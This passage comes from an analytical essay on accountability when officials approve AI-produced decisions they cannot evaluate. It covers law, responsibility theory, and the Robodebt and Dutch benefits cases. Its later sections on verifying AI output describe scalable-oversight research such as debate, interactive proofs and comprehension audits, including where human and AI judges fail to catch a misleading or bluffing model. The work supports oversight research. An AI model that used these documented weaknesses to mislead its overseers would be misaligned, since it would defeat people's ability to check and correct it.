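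| UK Act of 2025 | Enough for "meaningful" involvement | No minimum | Not spelled out |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | No minimum | Must be able to disregard, override or stop the system |

These rules don't say how much time a reviewer must have for each file, which is a serious gap. Even a reviewer with excellent training and full authority can't examine 400 files a day carefully, yet an employer can assign that many without breaking the letter of any of these rules. A court could still find that such a review wasn't meaningful.

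### When judges ask for more than authorisation

Judges tend to demand more when a decision singles someone out. The stockyard agents were entitled to a hearing on the fees they charged. But when Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%, the US Supreme Court held in 1915 that the owners had no right to individual hearings. Justice Holmes thought that people affected by a general rule have to protect themselves through their power over those who make it. This argument supports authorisation where many people share a burden and can vote about it. It works less well for a few villages that lose a maternity ward, since they can easily be outvoted.

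Judges also demand more of approvers who could easily have obtained better information. Trans Union's directors could have waited a week and paid for a valuation, and the Australian minister's department already had the company's correction. The judges in these cases could see what the approvers should have done differently. They examined whether people had read, asked questions and waited, because those actions leave evidence. Nobody tested whether Trans Union's directors would have understood a valuation.

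The Delaware judges' standard works badly for a decision that no human could evaluate. A careful minister could meet it by taking a month over the hospital plan, hiring advisers and keeping minutes of every meeting, and still be unable to tell the plan from a worse one. The 1936 ruling would be harder to satisfy, because it requires an official to appraise the evidence. If nobody could do that, a legislature that wanted to use the system would have to stop promising people such a hearing.

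The GDPR's rules become circular when a reviewer can't weigh the relevant data. Her involvement isn't meaningful, so the decision counts as solely automated. It may still be lawful under an exception, for example if the person it affects consented. That person can then ask for human intervention, but whoever intervenes can't weigh the data either. The British Act produces the same result in fewer steps.

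Article 14 can be read leniently or strictly. On a lenient reading, it requires only that an overseer know where engineers have tested a system, watch for malfunctions and be able to switch it off, all of which is possible without being able to judge any of the system's recommendations. But the article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and on a strict reading nobody effectively oversees a system whose harmful recommendations look just like its good ones. Companies would then have to keep such systems out of high-risk uses. The World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee overseers the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. It recommends that overseers demonstrate that they can override a system and regularly practise the work without it, which would help only with work that people can do.

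A 2020 British ruling on facial recognition took a more practical approach. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken equality law because they had never checked whether their software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, but the court held that commercial secrecy didn't excuse the police from their own duty. They had to test the software for bias or have somebody independent do so, which is possible even if nobody can follow how it recognises a face.

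The minister's officials would probably have to look for discrimination in the hospital plan in much the same way. But the newer rules would hardly affect the minister. Article 22 protects people from decisions about them as individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide who is eligible for health care but doesn't obviously include one that divides money between regions. A patient could demand an explanation and a human reviewer if software refused her a wheelchair, but probably couldn't demand either under these rules if it closed the only maternity ward in her valley.

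## Whether anyone can answer for a decision they could not evaluate

Two years after the minister signed the hospital plan, the new stroke units in the north are half empty. Two women from a valley that lost its maternity ward have given birth in ambulances. A parliamentary committee asks the minister why she closed the ward. She can truthfully reply that the AI system recommended it, that the law let her approve it, and that she had no way of telling whether it was a good idea.

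### What remains of accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can question her and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but if no consequences were possible, she would only be supplying information. Publishing documents isn't enough either, because they may go unexamined.

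The minister can still inform the committee by handing over the plan, the supplier's contract, and her questions to the system with its answers. But she can't justify closing this particular ward except by repeating the system's reasons. The committee can question her, but soon only the system will be able to answer, and the members can't check its answers any better than she could. They can see that the stroke units are half empty, but they can't tell whether another plan would have worked better.

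A committee can demand the resignation of the person who approved a decision even if nobody understands what went wrong. Punishment is therefore the easiest part of accountability to keep, but it does little good if nobody knows what it is for.

However, Bovens says actors must account for their conduct, and what the minister did was rely on the system. She can explain why she trusted it, what tests she asked for and whose advice she took, and a committee of ordinary politicians can judge her answers. This may not satisfy a patient who asked why her ward closed and was told why the minister trusted the system.

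### Blame, liability, answerability and repair

People who want someone to be "responsible" for the ward may want different things. Blame implies fault, so it would be unfair if the minister had a good justification or excuse for signing. Liability means having to accept a legal penalty or pay compensation, and the law sometimes imposes it without fault. Answerability is a duty to explain oneself, especially to the people one has harmed. The duty to repair means having to put things right, for instance by stationing an ambulance in the valley, and it can fall on a new minister who had nothing to do with the plan.

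Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes answerability from blame using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but the parents could rightly complain if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything that duty required. The answer needn't be technical, and the driver might only have to say that he took care and that the accident was beyond his control.

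By this standard, the minister is answerable for harm the closure causes, since she put the plan into effect and her office includes a duty to protect patients. But she owes a fuller answer than the driver, who didn't choose to lose control of the lorry. She knowingly signed a plan she couldn't judge, so she has to explain why she accepted so little control.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He thinks people are responsible only for what they can control while knowing the relevant facts. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines whether the user or the manufacturer is responsible. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

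Learning machines don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that studies traffic in an office tower and keeps adjusting its settings. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed since it left the factory. Better programming couldn't have ruled out all such errors either, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias doesn't think human checking solves the problem, since people often use these machines where no expert is available or fast enough.

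This argument is strong for the particular error but weaker for the decision to use the machine. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that ignorance excuses officials only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a specific mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The minister couldn't have known which estimate was wrong, but she knew that some might be and that she wouldn't notice.

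Whether she was negligent also depends on her alternatives. Thompson mentions Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or let the ship sink. If the minister's only other option was to leave 120 hospitals without a budget, she doesn't deserve blame for signing. She may still deserve blame for getting into that position, for example by dismissing the analysts who used to write the plans.

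### Too many people to ask

Governments had trouble locating responsibility long before they used AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In the hospital plan, the contributors also include the supplier's engineers, the people who prepared the hospital records and whoever turned the government's aims into numbers. Bovens writes of organisations run by "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and some of the people who contributed to the hospital plan will have left before anything goes wrong.

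He describes four ways for a forum to cope. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids the need to find out who did what. It can hold the person at the top to account for everything, as parliaments traditionally do with ministers. It can treat every member as accountable for the whole, which is rarely fair except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which is the fairest method but requires the most investigation. Even then, Thompson points out, the harm may be far greater than the individual faults combined.

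Kiener thinks that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused it. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's.

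Kiener is probably right that dozens of people owe the patients in the valley an answer. But a committee could hear 60 truthful witnesses, each describing a small part of the work, and still not learn why the ward closed. Kiener accepts that having so many people answerable is hard to deal with in practice.

Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must look for flaws in how an organisation works and fix them or recommend changes. A forum then knows whom to question when something fails. He wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that the two requirements can conflict. They would conflict badly in the hospital case, because the people who know most about the system work for its supplier.

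### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have also tried to specify how much control people need over a machine to be responsible for what it does. An influential account of "meaningful human control", developed in the debate about autonomous weapons, has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well until it was given a photograph of a husky in the snow, which it labeled a wolf.

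The hospital system could make a similar mistake. Suppose it closes maternity wards where births have been falling. That is sensible if fewer women in the area are having babies. But births would also fall at a ward that had too few midwives and was sending women elsewhere. The system would then be tracking a staff shortage rather than a lack of need, and the plan would look just as reasonable. The minister doesn't have to detect this herself for the system to meet the condition, but somebody has to be able to show that the system responds to the right things.

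The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to recognise that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Nobody meets both if the supplier's engineers know the system's weaknesses but assume that the minister will deal with them, while the minister accepts responsibility but thinks the system is better than it is.

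The minister could meet the tracing condition without being able to evaluate the plan, because it requires her to understand the system's limits rather than judge each of its decisions. Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible because he was sober enough to know better when he started drinking. Similarly, the minister may have had no real choice when the plan reached her desk, but more choice earlier, when her government bought the system and set the deadline.

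### When the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can similarly protect a system's reputation by taking the blame for failures they could barely control.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the part of the system that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident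 worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers of the control room and the managers who had put up with a faulty pipe for weeks.

She also mentions the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver, who according to police had been watching a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The driver deserved some blame, but Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had given one person the job of staying alert for hours while almost nothing happened.

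The minister resembles the operators when she faces the committee, but in other ways she is more like the plant's managers. She could have demanded better tests, bought a different system or not bought one, while her junior officials could not. If she made each regional manager countersign the part of the plan for their region, they would fit the description of a crumple zone much better than she does, because they too would be unable to evaluate the plan but would have had no power over the testing or the purchase.

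### Holding the approver strictly liable

One could reply that approvers should be strictly liable for bad outcomes, meaning that they pay damages even if they aren't at fault. An approver would then have a reason to refuse anything she can't assess. Strict liability also means a court doesn't have to decide how careful she should have been, which is difficult when nobody knows what careful use of a new system looks like.

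Suppose that one plan in ten is seriously harmful, that all the harmful ones come to light, and that the minister loses 100 if she has signed one. If she signs without any checks, her expected loss is 10. For 3, she can hire analysts who would catch eight out of ten harmful plans. That reduces her expected loss to 2, or 5 including the analysts, so she hires them, as supporters of strict liability hope.

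If nobody can tell harmful plans from good ones, analysts are a waste of money, and the minister can only sign or refuse. If signing is worth 12 to her, perhaps because voters like a minister who gets things done, she will sign every plan, and one minister in ten will lose 100 for being unlucky. If signing is worth only 8 to her, she will refuse every plan, including the nine in ten that would have done no serious harm. Refusing is a good outcome if the old way of planning was about as safe and effective, but a bad one if the system's plans save many more lives than they take. She would refuse even then, because she would be punished for the failures while patients got most of the benefits.

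Strict liability also works poorly when harm stays hidden. If only one harmful plan in five is discovered, her expected loss from signing blindly falls to 2. The analysts would reduce that loss by 1.6 but still cost 3, so she won't hire them. She also has a new reason to keep the harm hidden.

So strict liability is useful when the liable person can find out more, can safely refuse, and can't easily hide the results. A health ministry or a supplier is more likely to meet these conditions than a junior reviewer. At UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, for example, staff risked discipline for departing too far from an algorithm's projections, so making them liable as well would only have put them at risk whether they followed the projections or not. But approvers with more power may escape liability altogether, as many directors of Delaware companies have.

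Criminal law mostly reserves strict liability for minor regulatory offences, because a serious conviction publicly marks someone as a wrongdoer. Making the ministry or its supplier compensate patients without proof of fault is easier to defend. Patients would not have to find the faulty estimate themselves, and the organisation would have a reason to look for it.

### Taking responsibility, and leaving some gaps open

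If nobody is responsible for a harm, someone could perhaps take responsibility voluntarily. Kiener (2025) suggests that taking responsibility could be a "normative power", meaning an ability to create duties by declaring them, as people do when they promise. This power covers answerability but not blame, because people can't make themselves guilty by declaring that they are. It is also limited to people who were involved in developing or using the system, since patients, for example, might feel insulted if a stranger claimed responsibility for their hospital ward.

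The case for such a power is that people who have been harmed care whether somebody owes them an explanation or just happens to offer one. Being owed one shows that others take the harm seriously. But if taking responsibility is optional, many people will decline. A government could therefore make it a condition of office, so that anyone who became health minister would accept a duty to answer for the system's failures.

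The minister's declaration would at least tell patients whom to ask. But a duty to explain doesn't make her able to explain, and Thompson warns that officials often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. The declaration has value only if a forum can then question her and act on what it learns.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss. People may tell themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine can take it with less harm, if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible. A reviewer at Jotwell, who had called for closing accountability gaps in areas such as autonomous weapons, welcomed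 the challenge to that position.

The choice between maternity wards and stroke units may well be tragic, and the minister's guilt over it would not help patients. Letting a machine choose spares her that guilt, but it also leaves patients without someone who has to face them. It seems reasonable to spare her the guilt and still require her to explain why she let the machine choose. A government may also call a choice tragic when it was merely careless.

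### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how accountability can fail even when anyone could have evaluated the decision. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on income in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they honestly claimed benefits. People could receive a bill if they couldn't disprove the figures, which often required payslips that were years old. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

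The tribunal that heard benefit appeals identified the problem early. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, repeatedly ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. Officials didn't appeal his rulings, though an appeal might have produced a binding precedent, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Each ruling therefore helped only one person, and the scheme continued. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

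A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission used its power to demand documents and question witnesses to reconstruct who knew what. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal problem had gone away. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding.

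Holmes referred several people to other authorities in a sealed chapter. In 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken its code of conduct 97 times. It could penalise only those who still worked for the government. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six referrals. It agreed to investigate them in February 2025, after its inspector criticised how it had reached the earlier decision. Taxpayers bore most of the cost, through refunds and two settlements, the second of which added A$475 million in 2025.

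The commission could do all this because the flaw was a matter of simple arithmetic. Any real ignorance among the officials was negligent or deliberate, which Thompson doesn't excuse. By contrast, an inquiry into the hospital plan could find every email about the maternity ward and still not find the mistake.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch case is closer to the minister's, because some of the officials couldn't see the reasons for what they were reviewing. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded that they repay one or more full years of childcare benefits over small mistakes. From 2013, a learning algorithm scored claims for risk, partly by whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that nobody told them why a score was high.

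The algorithm influenced which parents came under suspicion, but officials chose to demand full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this harsh reading of the law until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself in a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*.

The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, his party came first in the election two months later, and in January 2022 he formed a new government with the same four parties. Resigning did him little political harm, though it would be too simple to say that he escaped accountability, because voters are a legitimate forum and had other things to consider, including the pandemic.

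Prosecutors decided not to pursue the tax authority. As Bovens notes, Dutch criminal law can reach local public bodies but not organs of the central state. The data protection regulator fined the authority, and the money went from one part of the state to another. The government promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, though many waited years for their cases to be settled. The tax authority stopped using the algorithm, but in February 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry warned that something similar could happen again.

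The fall of the Dutch government was the most dramatic consequence in either country. The court's 2019 reversal attracted far less attention but helped parents more, because it changed how much officials could demand from them.

### Ceremonial and effective accountability

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which officials show by behaving well, from accountability as a mechanism that lets a forum call them to account. A minister who apologises and resigns may display the virtue while the mechanism achieves nothing. Carney's tribunal, by contrast, found out what was wrong, but its rulings didn't affect the people who could have stopped the scheme.

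A useful test is whether the forum would treat a careful approver differently from a careless one. Suppose one minister spends a month testing the system and another signs its plan without testing anything. Both plans fail, and both ministers resign. If the committee can't tell the two ministers apart, the hearing is a ceremony, and future ministers will learn only that they need better luck. The same is true if both apologize and keep their jobs.

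The committee can tell the careful minister from the careless one if they leave evidence before anyone knows how the plan turned out. The careful minister could record which of the system's forecasts she relied on, who was in charge of looking for flaws, and what would make her reverse course. She might promise to review the closure if the stroke units were less than two-thirds full after a year, and to keep the ward's building until then. The committee could judge her by whether she kept those promises, without having to judge the plan. But a careless minister could fill her record with tests that any plan would pass, so somebody has to know which tests would expose a bad plan.

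## Whether people can check decisions they do not understand

Few people could work out in their heads which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. They don't need to know how somebody found the numbers, or whether that person is honest. If the hospital plan came with a similarly easy test, the minister could check the plan without understanding it.

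Understanding a decision means grasping why it is right. Someone who understood the plan could explain it to a patient and say how it should change if the budget shrank. But people can have good evidence that a decision is right without understanding it, just as a patient can know from large trials that a drug works without knowing how. Evaluation requires only this kind of evidence, since it means telling good proposals from bad ones more often than chance. Raz's condition that people be able to know who the better guide is also requires only this kind of evidence. Danaher and Lazar ask for more, because they think governments owe people reasons as well as results.

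A system's track record can provide such evidence for forecasts that people can grade often, but not for a plan made once a year. The minister could also ask the system for a certificate, or ask it questions that it would probably fail if it were bluffing.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A certificate is extra information that lets people confirm an answer with far less work than it took to find. To support a claim that nobody will live more than an hour from a maternity ward, the system can attach a list of every village with its nearest ward and the route. A clerk with a map can check the list without trusting the system. A track record is weaker evidence, because a system that is usually right may be wrong this time.

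Certificates can sometimes show that no better plan exists. Suppose the ministry wants to open as many ambulance stations as it can with 12 million, and each costs at least 2 million. No plan can open more than six, so a plan that opens six is the best possible. Mathematicians can prove similar limits for far more complicated plans, as long as the aims and constraints have a suitable mathematical form. But such a proof assumes that the plan's costs, forecasts and priorities are right. The system could prove that its plan prevents as many deaths as possible according to its own estimates, even if those estimates are wrong.

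### Two balls and a bluffer

Some claims have no short certificate, but people can still test them by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. His friend says that one is red and the other green, but he suspects she is teasing him. He shows her a ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. He then shows her the balls again and asks whether he swapped them.

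If the balls differ in colour, she will always answer correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and she will be right half the time. A bluffer has a one in four chance of passing two rounds and about a one in a million chance of passing 20. If she passes all 20, the man has excellent evidence that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know what red looks like or which ball is red.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It works only if he chooses at random and hides his choice, because a bluffer who noticed that he swapped the balls every other time would pass every round. The balls also can't differ in any other way. If one has a scratch, his friend could pass even if both are red. He also has to remember whether he swapped them. If he gets this wrong one time in 100, an honest friend has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of 20 rounds.

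### Questioning a language model

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply this structure to people who question language models, and allow for such human mistakes. In their main example, a model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, she picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. The check passes only if the entries match the original records and meet the requirement.

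Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when she performs it correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does perform it correctly. Even if every check she botches ends in a pass, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

1 − c × (1 − q).

She starts with a total of 1 and divides it by this number each time the claim passes a check. If she wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, she accepts once the total reaches 20 (1 divided by 0.05). She rejects the claim if any check fails or if she runs out of time first. Zhang and colleagues prove that her risk then stays within 5%, however the model adapts its answers.

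A true claim can also fail if the model gives an inadequate answer or she makes a mistake. Its chance of passing every round is at least the product of each round's chance that neither happens. More rounds therefore protect better against false claims but make her more likely to reject a true one. For the colour-blind man, q is 0.5. If c is 0.99, a false claim has at most a 50.5% chance of passing each round, so he needs five rounds to bring his risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. An honest friend would pass all five at least 95% of the time.

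The schedule is much harder to check. If it has 100 requirements and one conflict, a random draw misses the conflict 99% of the time. With c at 0.9, the organiser would need more than 300 passes. Checking every requirement twice would be better, since it takes 200 checks and would miss the conflict about 1% of the time if her mistakes are independent.

Random checks are better at finding widespread faults than rare ones. Suppose the hospital plan uses 5,000 estimates and 5% of them are badly wrong. An analyst who could recognise a bad estimate would have a 99% chance of finding at least one by checking 100 at random. If only one estimate is badly wrong, her chance falls to 2%, even if the decision to close a ward depends on that estimate.

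Several easy checks can also be safer than one hard one. Zhang and colleagues describe someone checking a model's multiplication of two large tables of numbers. They assume that if she redoes the whole calculation, she gets it right about 94% of the time, which leaves a 6% risk of accepting a wrong answer. Each round of a quick random test would catch a wrong answer at least half the time if she did it correctly, and five rounds reduce the risk to about 3%.

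Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model did the questioning, but it didn't follow the random procedure that their proofs require. With one pair of models, 94% of the answers that the questioner accepted unchanged on a set of difficult science questions were correct, compared with 51% of the rest. On a harder exam, the same questioner accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers and 25% of the right ones. Conversation without the random checks evidently doesn't provide the same protection.

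### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematics is the clearest case of checking without understanding. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, the chosen axioms and earlier results. An AI system can write a proof with millions of steps, and if the proof assistant accepts it, mathematicians can be confident that it is correct even if none of them has read it. They have to trust the small part of the proof assistant that does the checking, but not the AI.

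Somebody still has to understand the statement that the AI proved. In the proof assistant Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because those don't include negative numbers. Someone who forgot this could write a theorem that doesn't mean what they intended, and Lean would still accept a correct proof of it. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. Suppose a system proves that any hospital budget would reduce stroke deaths if it kept all the wards open and cost less than last year's. If no such budget exists, the statement is true but the minister learns nothing from it.

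Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than following a long proof, so this is still worthwhile. Experts can also study a proof later. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with help from an AI model and together with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. She then gave talks explaining it, and Aaronson thinks she probably understands it as well as anyone.

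Experts can't check every result. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI is more frequently producing, almost entirely on its own, work comparable to papers at major theory conferences. One of those conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), has responded by asking authors to show that they understand what they submit.

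STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for their papers. Each author can submit at most five papers, under their own name and in public. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantial use. They must also send a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare the slides with AI, but an author has to give the talk, and it should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

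STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why they matter. The organisers feared that submissions could rise from about 800 to 1,600 or more, leaving no time for proper discussion. They also expected more mediocre papers from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

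The organisers want authors to understand their papers because a conference exists partly for people to learn from each other. None of their reasons is that AI-written proofs are likely to be wrong. A hospital manager could likewise want the minister to understand the plan, since someone who understood it could tell him how to adapt it when a boiler explodes, which a certificate wouldn't help him do.

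The video is a fairly weak test, because an author could memorize an AI-written script and nobody would interrupt with a question. It is still a stricter requirement than those of the research repository arXiv. Maruccia (2026) reports that arXiv's code of conduct makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however it was produced, and that moderators can ban people for a year for leaving in obvious AI errors. An author could honestly accept that responsibility for a computer-checked proof she didn't understand.

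### Letting a weaker judge decide

Most of the minister's questions have answers that cannot be formally proved. Researchers on scalable oversight are looking for ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. One of the best-known proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person, or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right.

Debate between two systems rests on the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Suppose one system recommends closing a maternity ward because births there have fallen, and the other attributes the fall to a shortage of midwives. A minister would never have found the shortage among thousands of estimates, but she can now ask for the staffing records. Debate won't help her if the argument never reaches a claim she can check, or if both systems make the same mistake.

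Debate helped people somewhat in the experiments reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people which of two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments was true, and made sure that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

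A score of 58% on questions with two possible answers is only a little better than guessing, and with about 90 judges it could easily be luck. Other results are more encouraging. Combining individual judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Across the experiments where people judged a debate on the same question, those who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. A minister could use debate to find the few questions she can settle and send the rest to somebody else.

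Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges, which companies would need for large volumes of work. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after them, while Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from 85% to 79%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their answers. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave in more often than those in a mistaken minority. With a mixture of models, the reverse happened.

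### When the gap in ability grows

An oversight method for future systems has to work when the judge is much less capable than the systems it judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to catch the other doing something wrong or deceptive. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

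In debate, stronger judges made better decisions, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading a judge, presumably because their opponents were stronger too. Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how well debate would work across a 400-point gap. Even if people used a chain of models, with each overseeing a slightly stronger one, the estimated success rate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a judge who picked a side at random. The estimates for the other three games were between 9% and 14%, although random play almost never wins those.

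*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) questions how encouraging it is that stronger judges did better in the study by Engels and colleagues. The questions didn't get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. That wouldn't help with questions that no judge can answer.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In one, 192 people questioned a language model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all the model's initial answers. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped them when the model was wrong, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall.

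In the other study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an AI system's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes, or roughly 16 hours in total. They were only 74% accurate. A group that also got AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, as did ten people who had no AI help. Research made participants more confident in the AI's answers even when those were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who finds that one of the AI's claims is true may trust its conclusion more, even though the mistake is elsewhere.

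The models in these studies are old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that gives people more reason to believe a wrong answer. The minister's staff could easily spend a month confirming hundreds of true statements in the hospital plan and still be reassured about a bad decision. They would probably do better to choose their checks before reading the system's case for the plan, as Zhang's conference organiser does.

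Recent work with AI judges also suggests that checking matters more than argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer programming and logic problems and another criticise the answers. The criticism helped the judge in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to treat its disagreement as evidence in itself. A single criticism worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

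The two systems can also cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), they work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the results of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. Weak judges may find agreement easier to follow, but it is also dangerous for them because they are the least likely to notice when both systems agree on something false.

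### Auditing what people understand

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a ban on AI systems replicating or upgrading themselves unless people explicitly approve it and help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that such approval means nothing unless people understand what they are approving. They know of no leading AI company that has documented using methods like debate in its regular work. They also think the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm people long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

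One proposal is a comprehension audit, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. The audit works much like a doctoral oral exam, and the people questioned can't use AI to answer. They must thoroughly understand how the work was designed, how the resulting software behaves and how they carried out the project, and they must know the results well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each important part.

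If the team failed an audit, it would have to stop developing that work, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on it until the team fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its permission to release products and have to withdraw affected ones. Auditors would examine only a sample, but nobody would know in advance what they might pick.

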